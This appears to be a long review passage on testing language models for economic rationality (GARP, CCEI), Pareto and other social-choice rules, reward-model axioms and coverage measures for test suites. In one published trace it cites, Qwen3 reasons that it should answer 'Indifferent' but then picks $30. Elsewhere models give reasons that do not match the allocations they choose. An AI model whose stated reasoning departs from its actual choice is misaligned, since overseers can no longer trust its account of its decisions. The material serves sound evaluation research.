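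A *money-pump index* measures how much money a trader could extract from a model. If the rounds repeat, the trader can buy pears for £8 in round 1 and sell them to the model for £10 in round 2, then do the same with plums and apples. The trader's profit is £6 on every £30 the model spends, or 20%.

*On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) argues that it is wrong to read a CCEI of 0.8 as "wasting 20% of income", a common reading that the agreement between the two measures here encourages. In one of the paper's examples, scaled up, a shopper spends £10 on each of two bundles. The first would have cost £8 at the second round's prices, and the second £5 at the first round's prices. The CCEI is again 0.8, because dropping the weaker of the two comparisons breaks the circle. But the shopper could have saved £7 out of £20, or 35%, by buying each bundle at the other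 round's prices.

Echenique accepts a narrower reading, that under some utility function the shopper could never have bought a better bundle for 20% less. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) defends the index on similar grounds.

He also shows that the index can rank shoppers badly. Alice and Bob each have two conflicting sets of tastes. Over ten rounds, Alice follows one set nine times and the other once, while Bob switches every round. Both have a CCEI of 0.8, so a model that makes one odd choice in ten can get the same score as one that keeps switching. The two shoppers do differ in the minimum number of choices one must drop for the rest to satisfy GARP, which is one for Alice and five for Bob.

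Andrews warns that the CCEI can miss violations that depend on ties. Suppose apples and pears both cost £10 and the model buys apples, and then apples fall to £8 and it buys pears. This breaks GARP. But the first comparison rests on an exact tie, so it disappears as soon as e drops below 1, and the CCEI is 1, the same as for a model with no violations. The money-pump index is 10% here, and in general it is positive exactly when GARP fails. However, it can jump. If the model had bought a tiny amount of apple with its pears in the second round, that bundle would have cost slightly more than £10 in the first, the first comparison would no longer hold, and the index would drop from 10% to zero. Andrews considers such jumps a disadvantage for a measure that developers might also use as a penalty in training.

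He therefore keeps the CCEI and designs the test to avoid ties. With probability one, the CCEI equals 1 only when GARP holds, provided that the tester draws prices independently from a continuous range, the model spends its whole budget, and each choice depends only on that round's prices and income. Rounded prices such as £8 and £10 break the first condition, and leaving earlier rounds in the prompt may break the last.

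### GPT-3.5 with 100 points to spend

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, ran the first such test of a language model. GPT-3.5-turbo divided 100 points between two goods in each of 25 rounds with random prices. The task had four versions, in which the goods were two risky assets, a payment today and one in a month, money for itself and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. The researchers repeated each version 100 times, for a total of 10,000 choices, and ran a parallel experiment with 347 Americans.

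For the first two columns of scores in the table, Chen and colleagues wrote prices in the form "1 point = X units". For the third, they wrote the same prices as "Y points = 1 unit". For the fourth, the model picked from 11 ready-made bundles.

| Goods | Runs without a violation | Mean CCEI, GPT-3.5 | Mean CCEI, people | GPT-3.5, prices rewritten | GPT-3.5, 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky assets | 95 of 100 | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
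| Now or later | 89 of 100 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Self or stranger | 81 of 100 | 0.997 | 0.967 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat or tomatoes | 92 of 100 | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

In the first columns, GPT-3.5 was more consistent than people. Rewriting the prices left the budgets unchanged but lowered all of GPT-3.5's scores, and by more than it lowered people's. The score of 0.698 is not far above what random choice can produce. *Experimental evidence of physician social preferences* simulated 25,000 subjects choosing at random from a different set of budgets, and they averaged 0.60. GPT-3.5 also nearly stopped responding to prices. With the original wording, it bought less of a good almost every time the good's relative price rose, but with the new wording, the correlation between relative price and quantity was close to zero for the first two pairs of goods and positive for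 the third.

A high score means little unless random choices would score lower. Suppose one good costs twice as much as the other in round 1, and the prices swap in round 2 while the budget stays the same. Someone who picks a random point on each budget line breaks GARP only if both picks fall on the third of the line that was affordable in the other round. The chance of this is one in nine, so random choice passes 89% of the time. With Chen and colleagues' 25 budgets, only 0.1% of simulated random choosers passed.

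The test is still narrow. Chen and colleagues note that with two goods, checking pairs of choices is as good as checking longer chains, so a circle like the one in the fruit example cannot arise unless some pair already conflicts. Andrews points out that testers can easily give language models more goods and budgets than human subjects would tolerate.

Some empty strategies pass however many budgets the test uses. A model that always spends half its money on each good will pass, because constant shares maximise a Cobb-Douglas utility function. This strategy is the counterpart of answering 50% to every forecasting question. It would also pass Chen and colleagues' check on how the model responded to prices, since a fixed sum buys less of a good when its price rises.

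### Reasoning, position and irrelevant options

GPT-3.5 is now an old model, and later studies suggest that models do better when they reason before answering. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models on four axioms that together imply that an agent maximises expected utility. For completeness, they offered each pair of options, such as $100 today or $105 tomorrow, in both orders, and counted a failure if the choice changed or the model refused to compare. For transitivity, they asked about all three pairs in a set of three options.

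The continuity test compared $20 for certain with a gamble that paid $30 with probability p and $10 otherwise, as p rose from 0 to 100% in steps of five points. The model should switch between the two options only once. The independence test measured whether a preference stayed the same when both options gained the same chance of a third outcome. If the model prefers $30 to $20, it should also prefer a 67% chance of $30 to a 67% chance of $20 when both gambles pay $10 otherwise.

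Models that reasoned before answering complied more often, across model families and sizes. This may reflect better arithmetic more than firmer preferences. In the continuity and independence tests, the prompt told the model to maximise its money, so any model that can compute an expected value and follow an instruction will pass. The prompts in the other two tests did not always state a goal, but Tak and colleagues found that reasoning models tend to maximise expected gains even when not told to.

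The tests score only the answers. In one trace that Tak and colleagues published, Qwen3 is offered a choice between $20 and $30, reasons that an AI cannot receive money, concludes that it should reply "Indifferent", and then picks the $30.

Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models without reasoning on the investment portfolios described earlier. The models always favoured a portfolio with higher return and lower risk, and their choices were nearly always transitive, but they violated two other axioms much more often.

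The first is that identical options should get equal treatment. Buchanan and Foster offered each of 170 portfolios against itself, labelled A and B, and scored a model 1 if it chose each label half the time and 0 if it always chose the same one. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.836, GPT-4o 0.009, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4 both 0.000. A score of 0.009 corresponds to choosing one label about 99.5% of the time. Buchanan and Foster point out that favouring one label does no harm when the options are identical, since the investor gets the same portfolio either way. It can do harm when the options are only nearly equal, as grant applications near a funding cut-off often are.

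The second axiom is *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Adding a third portfolio that is worse than both A and B should not change the odds of choosing A over B. Buchanan and Foster's index for this is 1 if the odds stay the same and falls towards 0 the more they shift. It ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B down to 0.122 for Gemma 4, with GPT-4o at 0.301. An index of 0.122 means the odds change by a factor of about 15, which would turn a 50–50 choice into 94% to 6%. Most choices were not close to even, so the models usually still preferred the same option, but more or less strongly.

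These failures do not contradict the high transitivity scores, which come from answers averaged over both orders. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes from the wider literature that results on models' rationality depend on the prompt, the model, its version and what the choices are about. Passing a test on portfolio choices is therefore weak evidence that a model would pass one on grant applications.

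### Bad aims, disconnected beliefs and different roles

Models with very different preferences can pass every check. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards two attitudes to risk, one almost neutral and one cautious, and its choices closely matched both targets. Each attitude fits a utility function, so no axiom can determine which of the two models the investor should use. Tak and colleagues found something similar when they told Qwen3 to act afraid. It almost stopped gambling, however good the odds, but its compliance with the axioms fell only modestly. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* applies GARP to the worm's food choices and notes that satisfying it neither requires nor demonstrates reasoning.

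A model can also have coherent probabilities and orderly preferences that are unrelated to each other. Suppose it has £10 to spend on rain tickets, which pay £1 if it rains, and dry tickets, which pay £1 if it doesn't. Rain tickets cost 60 pence and dry tickets 40 pence, and it buys 12 rain tickets and 7 dry ones. Later it has £20, the prices have swapped, and it buys 14 rain tickets and 24 dry ones. These purchases satisfy GARP because the model couldn't have afforded the second bundle in the first round. But for a buyer who dislikes risk, the first purchase makes sense only if the chance of rain is at least 60%, and the second only if it is at most 40%, so if the forecast hasn't changed, no single probability of rain can explain both purchases.

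Andrews recommends a test by Echenique and Saito that detects this, and reports that nobody appears to have run it on a language model. Like the other two checks, it is complete for finite data. It is also stricter, and some sensible agents would fail it. For example, it rules out preferring known to unknown odds, although some people consider that preference desirable in a system that faces real uncertainty. It also assumes that a pound is worth the same whether or not it rains.

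All of these checks assume that the answers come from one decision maker. Andrews advises giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions, such as a weather forecaster or a household shopper, and testing consistency only within that role. A shopper and a pension adviser need not share the same attitude to risk, so a model that plays both may only need to be consistent within each role. Human data show that pooling different contexts can exaggerate inconsistency. In *For Love or Reward?*, people divided money between themselves and either a parent or a stranger. Their money-pump losses were small when the researchers analysed the two recipients separately and much larger when they pooled them, because people were more willing to give to one than to the other.

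The tester has to fix the roles in advance, or they could excuse any violation by calling each prompt a separate role. Andrews treats prompts that differ only in wording as the same role, so a model that chooses differently when the same prices are written another way has broken the axiom. By that standard, the drop in GPT-3.5's scores understates its inconsistency, because Chen and colleagues scored each wording separately and did not test whether the choices under one wording were consistent with those under another.

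## Pareto and other rules about groups of people

A model that advises a group has to turn several people's preferences into one choice. Even if each person's preferences are consistent, the model may violate the Pareto principle by picking an option that everyone likes less than another available one.

### Weak Pareto, strong Pareto and efficient division

Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, had language models choose one of five options for two people who had rated each option from 0 to 10. One case looked like this:

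| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second person | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |

*Weak Pareto* rules out an option if everyone prefers another. This excludes A, because both people prefer C, and E, because both prefer D. *Strong Pareto* also rules out an option if another is better for at least one person and worse for nobody. This excludes B, because the first person likes B and D equally and the second prefers D. Neither rule determines whether to choose C, which has the highest total, or D, which has the highest minimum.

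Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, write an AI system as a function f that takes a question X and the preferences P₁, …, Pₙ of n people. If Y₁ and Y₂ are both possible outcomes, strong Pareto is the rule

if Y₁ ≽ᵢ Y₂ for every person i, and Y₁ ≻ᵢ Y₂ for at least one, then f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) ≠ Y₂.

For a model that divides goods, the outcomes are allocations. An allocation is *Pareto efficient* if no other allocation makes someone better off without making anyone worse off. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, give an example with three goods, worth 45, 20 and 35 to one person and 35, 40 and 25 to another. Throwing away a good that someone values is never efficient, but an allocation that gives out every good can be inefficient too. If the first person gets the second and third goods and the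 other person gets the first, their shares are worth 55 and 35 to them. Swapping the first and second goods would raise those values to 80 and 40. Each good can go to either person or to nobody, so there are 27 possible allocations, and only five are efficient.

| Rule | What the prompt contains | Example of a counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Weak Pareto | Everyone's ratings or rankings | The model picks E, although both people prefer D |
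| Strong Pareto | The same, with ties allowed | The model picks B, although D is better for one person and no worse for the other |
| Pareto efficiency | The value of each good to each person | The model's allocation is worth 55 and 35, and another is worth 80 and 40 |

A program can check all three. For a division of ten goods among four people, it may have to search about a million alternatives, which is still quick.

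Free text is harder to test because nobody can list every answer the model might have given. Bachmann and colleagues suggest sampling alternative answers and looking for one that everyone prefers, but this can miss better answers unless the tester knows the range of possible outputs well. They consider it more practical to ask the model the same question without giving it anyone's preferences. If everyone prefers that answer to the original, taking their preferences into account made the answer worse for all of them. They also recommend reporting how often a system breaks a rule, not only whether it ever does.

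### Generating agreement

The Pareto rules apply only where people agree, so random preferences rarely test them. Ten people choosing at random between two options all agree with probability 2/2¹⁰, or one in 512. Among 5,000 random profiles (lists of everyone's preferences), only about ten would be unanimous. If the ten people rank five options at random, at most 2% of profiles contain a pair that everyone ranks the same way.

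In *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2024) marked each rule as satisfied, violated or not applicable for a given profile. They trained small neural networks, not language models, to pick election winners. For each rule, they sampled 400 profiles to which it applied. The networks scored 100% on Pareto.

That score calls for caution for two reasons. The number of voters varied at random from 1 to 55 or 77, but when all rankings are equally likely, over 99% of the profiles with a unanimous preference have ten voters or fewer. The check may also be too lenient, because it gave 100% to anti-plurality, a voting rule that elects every option with the fewest last-place rankings. If a single voter ranks x first, y second and z last, x and y both win, although the only voter prefers x to y. A tester can catch such problems by first running the check on a rule known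 to break Pareto.

Some rules about groups apply whether or not the voters agree, so every profile tests them. *Anonymity* requires that the result stay the same when voters exchange their rankings. *Neutrality* requires that if the options are renamed, the winners are renamed in the same way. Two of the networks, which Hornischer and Terzopoulou had trained on several of the rules, satisfied anonymity in 78% and 85% of profiles and neutrality in 76% and 67%. These tests were strict, since one failure in 50 random shuffles counted as a violation. Bachmann and colleagues add *participation*, which requires that nobody get a worse outcome by stating their preferences than by staying silent. Testing it takes one run with the person's preferences and one without. They also point out that a system can satisfy anonymity by ignoring everyone's preferences.

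For Pareto, it is better to build the agreement into the profile than to wait for it. Suppose ten reviewers rank five grant applications and the model picks one to fund:

```
repeat 1,000 times:
    A, B = two of the five applications, at random
    for each of the ten reviewers:
        ranking = the five applications in random order
        if B is above A in ranking:
            swap A and B

    choice = model(the ten rankings)
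    if some application is above choice in all ten rankings:
        report the rankings and choice
```

Every ranking with A above B is equally likely, and the program discards nothing. But these cases are easy, since almost any sensible way of combining the rankings avoids B, which comes fourth out of five on average.

A generator can produce harder cases by making B attractive. Suppose four reviewers put C first, three put D first and three put E first, while all ten put A second and B third. B then beats every application except A in a majority vote, and A is nobody's first choice. The descriptions can also make B sound more deserving. For example, A and B might both propose the same software for reading X-rays, with B also offering free training to rural clinics. The prompt can also include irrelevant details, such as the reviewers' job titles or the history of the funding programme.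 To find out which options a particular model favours, the tester can ask it to choose without any rankings, and then give its choice B's place in the rankings.

The prompt has to state that only the reviewers' rankings determine the choice. Otherwise, a model that picks B may have judged the applications for itself. Each case also needs a second version in which A and B swap places in every ranking. A model that picks B both times is probably ignoring the reviewers. Varying the rankings, the descriptions and the irrelevant details separately helps the tester see which of them causes the failures. The resulting violation rate applies to these deliberately hard cases, not to ordinary committee votes.

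### Models as allocators and advisers

Hosseini and Khanna asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the fairest way to divide three to six goods, sometimes along with money. They used ten problems that economists had earlier given to people, and each model answered each problem 100 times. In nine of the ten, the allocations with the least inequality were not Pareto efficient. People often chose equality anyway, while the models mostly gave efficient allocations. In one problem, 32.6% of people chose the only perfectly equal division. GPT-4o chose it once, and the other models never did.

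The result reversed when the models picked from a menu in the same problem. GPT-4o and Claude chose the equal division more than 80% of the time, even though it was inefficient and the menu included options that were better by other standards. A Pareto violation rate can therefore depend heavily on whether the model constructs an allocation or selects one.

*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an open model on larger problems. One task was to give each person one object, with Pareto efficiency as the goal. When nobody's ranking has ties, this is easy to achieve by letting people take turns choosing their favourite remaining object. Yet the models' accuracy fell quickly as the number of people and objects grew, as it did for the other goals in the study, so passing a test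 with ten people is only weak evidence that a model would pass with fifty.

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) made the model one of the recipients. Four pirates had divided ten items, and in some versions the model could swap its share for another pirate's. Models accepted swaps that benefited both sides far more often than 150 human participants did. However, a purely selfish agent would accept these swaps too, so this is not evidence that the models care about efficiency. The models almost never accepted a swap that helped another pirate at their own expense, although some people did.

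Du's study comes closest to measuring a violation rate for current models. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus on 600 random profiles in which the option with the highest total rating differed from the one with the highest minimum. When the users let the model decide how to combine their ratings, GPT picked something other than these two options once, Claude 15 times and Qwen 5 times.

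Du did not count Pareto violations, but these numbers set an upper limit on them. Choosing the only option with the highest total cannot break strong Pareto, because any option that was better for one person and no worse for the other would have a higher total. Choosing the only option with the highest minimum cannot break it either, because any such better option would have a minimum at least as high. So at most 15 of Claude's 600 choices (2.5%) broke strong Pareto, and the limit is lower for the other models. In another 600 profiles, built from real film ratings, no choices broke it.

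Models that obeyed Pareto could still choose differently. In the random profiles, GPT and Qwen chose the highest total about 80% of the time and Claude 53%. In a separate check, repeating an identical prompt changed the choice in 8% of cases for GPT, 10% for Qwen and 20% for Claude. The models made no mistakes applying either rule when told which one to use. Du's test had only two users, though, and Du cites *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity* (2025) for the finding that accuracy at this task depends on how complex the group is and how the prompt presents the preferences.

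In other studies, models cast the votes themselves. *Generative AI voting* (2024) emulated more than 50,000 voters in 363 real elections, and *LLM Voting* (2024) found that the order in which options were listed influenced the models' votes. A Pareto test on such ballots checks only how the system combines them. If list order pushes every simulated voter towards A, the ballots will unanimously favour A even if the people they represent disagree.

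### Proving that a training method breaks Pareto

Sampling can estimate how often a system breaks Pareto, while a proof can establish that every method in a class must break it somewhere. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) gives such a proof for reward models, which developers use to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. Since people disagree, the scores combine their preferences, and Pareto says that if every rater prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer should score higher.

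Ge and colleagues describe each answer by a list of numerical features and score it with a weighted sum of them. The usual method, Bradley-Terry, chooses the weights that minimise a total penalty for disagreeing with the raters. Ge and colleagues proved that this method breaks Pareto for some sets of answers and raters, as does every similar method with a convex penalty, meaning one whose growth never slows as the disagreement gets larger.

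Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with an example that needs only one rater. With numbers filled in, answers a, b and c have the features (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.01, 0.01). The rater gives the features weights of 0.5 and 1, so a is worth 0.5, b 0 and c 0.005. The rater therefore prefers c to b.

If the squares of the reward model's weights must add up to 1, the penalty is lowest with weights of about 1 and 0.004. These give a score of 1 to a, 0 to b and −0.01 to c, so b wrongly beats c. Weights of 0.45 and 0.89 would get all three comparisons right, but they would put a only 0.45 above b, and the penalty falls as that gap widens. The gap between b and c is so small that getting their order wrong adds almost nothing to the penalty. With several raters, their disagreements can limit the weights, because large weights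 incur large penalties on disputed comparisons.

More flexible reward models can still violate Pareto. Hollender and Kraiczy proved this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with one hidden layer. Better data may help, since they also proved that, under suitable assumptions, weighted sums obey Pareto in an idealised setting where the compared answers differ by equal amounts and equally often in every direction.

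Ge and colleagues also give a method that always obeys Pareto. It chooses only among rankings that respect every unanimous preference, placing answers that win many majority contests as high as possible. It assumes that each rater's own ranking comes from a weighted sum, which ensures that at least one ranking respects every unanimous preference.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) found an incorrect value in the proof by Ge and colleagues. With the numbers as printed, one group of raters would not prefer the answer that everyone is supposed to prefer. The value can be corrected, and the theorem still holds. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* simulated a version with suitable numbers, using between 5 and 2,000 comparisons per pair of answers. The Bradley–Terry method's violation rate rose to 100% as the data increased,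 so a shortage of data did not cause the failure. The alternative method never violated the Pareto rule.

The theorem does not show how often violations occur in practice, so that has to be measured. Nasipuri and colleagues tested their own method on records of real deliberations, where it violated Pareto and majority preferences 16% less often in total than Bradley–Terry did. Hollender and Kraiczy note that agreement becomes less likely as the number of raters grows. They therefore apply Pareto to a handful of principles instead of people, so an answer that is both more helpful and less toxic should score higher.

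### Rules that cannot all hold

A model sometimes cannot obey every rule at once, so a violation is not always clearly a fault. Kenneth Arrow proved that certain reasonable rules for combining rankings are incompatible. As *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) states the theorem, no method that turns every profile of rankings into a group ranking of three or more options can satisfy weak Pareto, independence and non-dictatorship together. Independence means that the group's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.

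A set of people is decisive if the group ranks one option above another whenever everyone in the set does. The proof shrinks the decisive set.

1. By Pareto, the set of all people is decisive.
2. Split any decisive set of two or more people into two parts. Let the first part rank the options A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and everyone else C, A, B.
3. Both parts rank B above C, so the group does too. If the group ranks A above C, it sides with the first part against everyone else. If it does not, then B is above A, and it sides with the second part against everyone else.
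4. By independence, that part prevails on this pair whatever people think of the third option. A further argument from Pareto and independence extends its power to all pairs, so it is a smaller decisive set. Repeating the split ends with one person, who is a dictator.

Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Pareto can also conflict with individual rights. His example has one copy of a risqué novel and two people, Prude and Lewd. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. Suppose each person has the right to choose between reading the book himself and nobody reading it. Respecting Prude's right then means ranking "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it", and respecting Lewd's right means ranking "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it". But both prefer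 "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it". Whichever outcome a model picks, it overrides Prude's right, Lewd's right or their unanimous preference.

Every possible model would violate at least one of the three rules here. Before running a test suite, the tester should therefore check that its rules are jointly satisfiable (that some set of answers obeys them all). In Sen's case, a program needs to try only three outcomes. The same check reveals the conflict between equality and efficiency in Hosseini and Khanna's three-good example, where the only equal divisions give each person 35 or give both nothing, and neither is efficient.

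Independence compares answers across profiles, so the tester has to check the whole suite together to detect Arrow's conflict. With two people and three options there are 36 profiles, and about 10²⁸ ways to assign each one a group ranking without ties. Only two of these obey both Pareto and independence, and each copies the same person's ranking in every profile.

When rules conflict, a model's score on each should be compared with what known methods achieve, not with 100%. In Hornischer and Terzopoulou's comparison, the best of the established voting rules satisfied independence in 43% of sampled profiles, so a network that scored 41% did about as well. Whether the rules conflict also depends on what information the prompt gives. Arrow's theorem assumes that only rankings are available. If people give ratings on a scale that means the same for everyone, as Du's prompts stated, adding up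 the ratings satisfies Pareto, non-dictatorship and a version of independence in which only the ratings of the two options being compared matter.

A tester can't rely on the model to identify an impossible task. Hosseini and colleagues gave models allocation problems with stricter goals. Some of these problems had no solution, and the models often failed to detect this. Allowing them to answer "no solution" helped them detect these cases, but they also gave that answer for many solvable problems.

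### When a violation is a fault

A model may have good reasons to break Pareto even when its other rules are compatible. Ten factory owners may all prefer the cheaper of two waste plans, although it pollutes a village whose residents nobody consulted. Ten reviewers may all prefer application A because they believe it has ethical approval, when the file shows the ethics board refused it. A model asked for the fairest division may also accept a loss of efficiency for greater equality, as many participants in the study of division problems did.

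These cases do not excuse Pareto violations in general. Arrow's theorem means that some rule has to fail on some profiles, but that rule need not be Pareto, and the profile at hand may not be a difficult one. Plurality voting and the methods of Borda and Copeland always obey Pareto but can violate independence. Sen's conflict requires that people have rights over parts of the outcome, and a reviewer has no private right to decide which of two applications gets the money. If all ten reviewers prefer A, the prompt makes their rankings decisive and no other rule conflicts with choosing A, then picking B is an error.

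So a violation needs a stated reason, such as a right, a harm to outsiders or a false belief, and the tester should decide before the test which reasons count. The reason also has to fit the choice. Hosseini and colleagues compared models' reasoning with the allocations they selected, and found that the models often chose allocations that didn't achieve the goal they appeared to be pursuing. A program can check this, just as it can check Pareto. If a model defends an inefficient division as the most equal one, the tester can compute whether a more equal one was available and whether the model also puts equality first in similar cases.

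## Coverage of a vast input space

The tests described so far cover at most a few thousand cases of each kind. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000⁵⁰, or 10²⁵⁰, possible prompts of just 50 tokens, and grant applications are far longer. A computer that had tested a billion prompts per second since the Big Bang would have tested about 4 × 10²⁶ of them, or roughly one in 10²²³.

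The fraction of inputs tested is a useless measure of how thorough a test is, because it is practically zero after three tests or three trillion, and most of the prompts it counts are gibberish that nobody will ever send. The size of the space doesn't weaken the bound on the violation rate, though. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests, the bound is 0.1% whether the generator chooses among a million applications or 10²⁵⁰. But a bound on the overall rate doesn't show which sorts of application the test included, and the model may fail on every application of some rare sort.

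A coverage measure replaces the set of all inputs with a much shorter list of items, such as parts of the model or combinations of facts, and gives the share of those items that the tests have reached. This makes full coverage possible, but its value depends on whether tests that reach more items also find more faults.

### Neuron coverage

Programmers have long measured code coverage, the share of a program's statements that its tests run. This measure hardly works for a neural network, because the network runs nearly the same code on every input and its behaviour comes from numbers learned in training. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found in *DeepXplore* that a single random input could reach 100% code coverage in most of the systems they tested while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons, the small units that make up a network. They proposed measuring *neuron coverage* instead, which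 is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input.

The program DeepXplore starts with an ordinary input and several networks trained for the same task. It calculates how small changes to the input would affect the neurons and the outputs, then adjusts the input step by step to make the networks disagree and to activate more neurons. Disagreement serves as the oracle, because the networks can't all be right. In one case, a driving network steered left at a bend, but when the same picture was slightly darker, it steered right, into the guard rail. DeepXplore found thousands of errors in 15 networks, and its inputs reached 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random inputs.

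Pei and colleagues give the example of a network that tells faces from cars. It might have one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to red, and mistake a clown's face for a car. Random photographs would rarely include a red nose, and full neuron coverage doesn't require one, because an ordinary face and a red car together activate both neurons.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested whether raising neuron coverage helps find faults. They took two standard methods for altering an image until a network misjudges it, and added a term that rewards activating more neurons. They used the modified methods to generate 2,095 test suites for eight networks that read digits, recognise objects or steer cars. Of 64 results, only 2 showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and the share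 of images that fooled the network, while 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also went with less natural images in 44 of the 64. They warn against generating tests to maximise coverage, though they don't call the measure useless.

A year earlier, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggested why coverage had looked so effective. Inputs that fool a network exist almost everywhere in the space these measures divide up, so a search designed to find them will probably succeed whether or not it raises coverage.

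Later measures also have problems. One, NLC, uses the spread of the neurons' outputs instead of a threshold. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* that NLC can fall when a tester adds tests. If two inputs give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100, but adding two inputs with the values 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. The inventors of NLC therefore proposed counting only inputs that raise the figure. The result then depends on the order of the tests. In this example, it is 62.5 if the smaller values come first and 100 if they come last. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, the order alone could lower the measured coverage by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't tell how much remains to be covered.

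Most of this research used image networks. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven coverage measures on language models, the largest being a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They added noise to texts and found that the versions a model misclassified added only 0.32% more coverage than the harmless ones, so coverage rose mainly because the inputs were new. The measures were better at identifying varied test suites, which they did in 26 of 33 settings. But rewording can inflate coverage even when it adds no new meaning. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024), adding synonymous prompts raised neuron coverage by 3.16% and a count of activation patterns by 33.02%.

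Neuron coverage is poorly suited to testing axioms. Measuring it requires access to the model's internals, which many companies don't provide. It is also computed from individual runs, whereas a counterexample to monotonicity requires comparing two. A set of applications therefore has the same neuron coverage however the tester pairs them, even if no pair differs by exactly one merit.

### Combinations of named features

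A tester can instead list the features that matter and cover the combinations within each pair. With 20 yes/no features, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible applications. The features form only 190 pairs, and each pair has four combinations (both present, only the first, only the second, or neither), for a total of 760. A set of eight applications can include all 760 combinations.

To construct these, put each feature in exactly four of the eight applications. Every feature goes in application 1, and no two features get the same four. Three features might be assigned like this:

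| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot study | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Data manager | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Foreign partner | Yes | – | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Any two features occur together in application 1. Each also occurs somewhere without the other, because their sets of four applications differ. Together they appear in at most seven applications, so at least one application has neither. There are 35 ways to choose the other three applications for a feature, more than enough for 20 features. With only seven applications in total, every pair can be covered for at most 15 features.

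A monotonicity test needs eight such lists for each merit, made from the other 19 features. With 20 merits, that is 160 comparisons out of a possible 10,485,760. If the model lowers the score for adding a data manager whenever the application has a foreign partner but no pilot study, the 160 comparisons will include at least one where this happens. The same is true of any violation that depends only on the added merit and one or two other features. If the 160 comparisons were chosen at random, they would miss a particular violation of this kind about 13% of the time.

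This saving matters most when each comparison takes many runs. If detecting a small drop takes 640 runs per pair, 160 pairs need about 100,000 calls to the model and 3,000 pairs need 1.9 million. When each comparison takes only a few runs, random sampling also works well, because 3,000 random applications will almost certainly include every combination of values for any seven features. Neither method is reliable for faults that depend on many features at once. If the model marks down one particular merit only when ten other features have particular values, the fault affects one pair in 20,480, and 3,000 random pairs have an 86% chance of missing it.

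The result also depends on which features are listed. A sample might fully cover the 20 facts even though every prompt has the same layout. In the studies of gambles and budgets described earlier, rewriting the same chances or prices changed how consistent the models were. So besides what the application says, the list should include features such as the format of the prompt and the order of the facts.

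A program can also find the features itself. Kim and colleagues describe Input Domain Coverage, which trains a network to compress each input into a short list of features and then checks which combinations of features the tests contain. Its coverage correlates strongly with the number of faults found. Applying the same idea to neurons is much harder. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, each either on or off, pairs of neurons have 33.5 million possible combinations of states. Ren and colleagues left this measure out of their study because the computation required grows too fast.

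### Coverage of meaning

Free text has no natural list of features, so recent work tries to divide prompts by meaning. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) proposes two ways to do this. One uses an embedding model to group similar prompts into clusters, and checks that the tests include prompts from every cluster. The other builds prompts from templates that combine task types, styles and levels of complexity, and checks which combinations the tests include.

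Embeddings can also help remove near-duplicates. *Consistent and Distinctive* (2026) links similar prompts and selects a set in which no two are linked. The paper warns that the embedding model may not capture the kind of similarity that matters for the ability under test. This is a serious problem for monotonicity, because an application and its copy with one more merit have almost the same meaning. A program that removes near-duplicates might discard one application from every pair. It is safer to select varied applications first and add the merits afterwards.

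Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, instead measure coverage using the tested model's internal representations. They designed the measure for safety tests and wanted it to ignore synonyms and irrelevant prompts. They run a small set of prompts on the subject of interest through the model, record its internal activations, and find the main directions in which these vary. Coverage then depends on how strongly the test prompts activate each direction, alone and in combination. In their experiments, redundant and irrelevant prompts hardly affected the result, unlike with neuron coverage. But the directions come from the initial prompts, so the measure may miss a topic that those prompts leave out.

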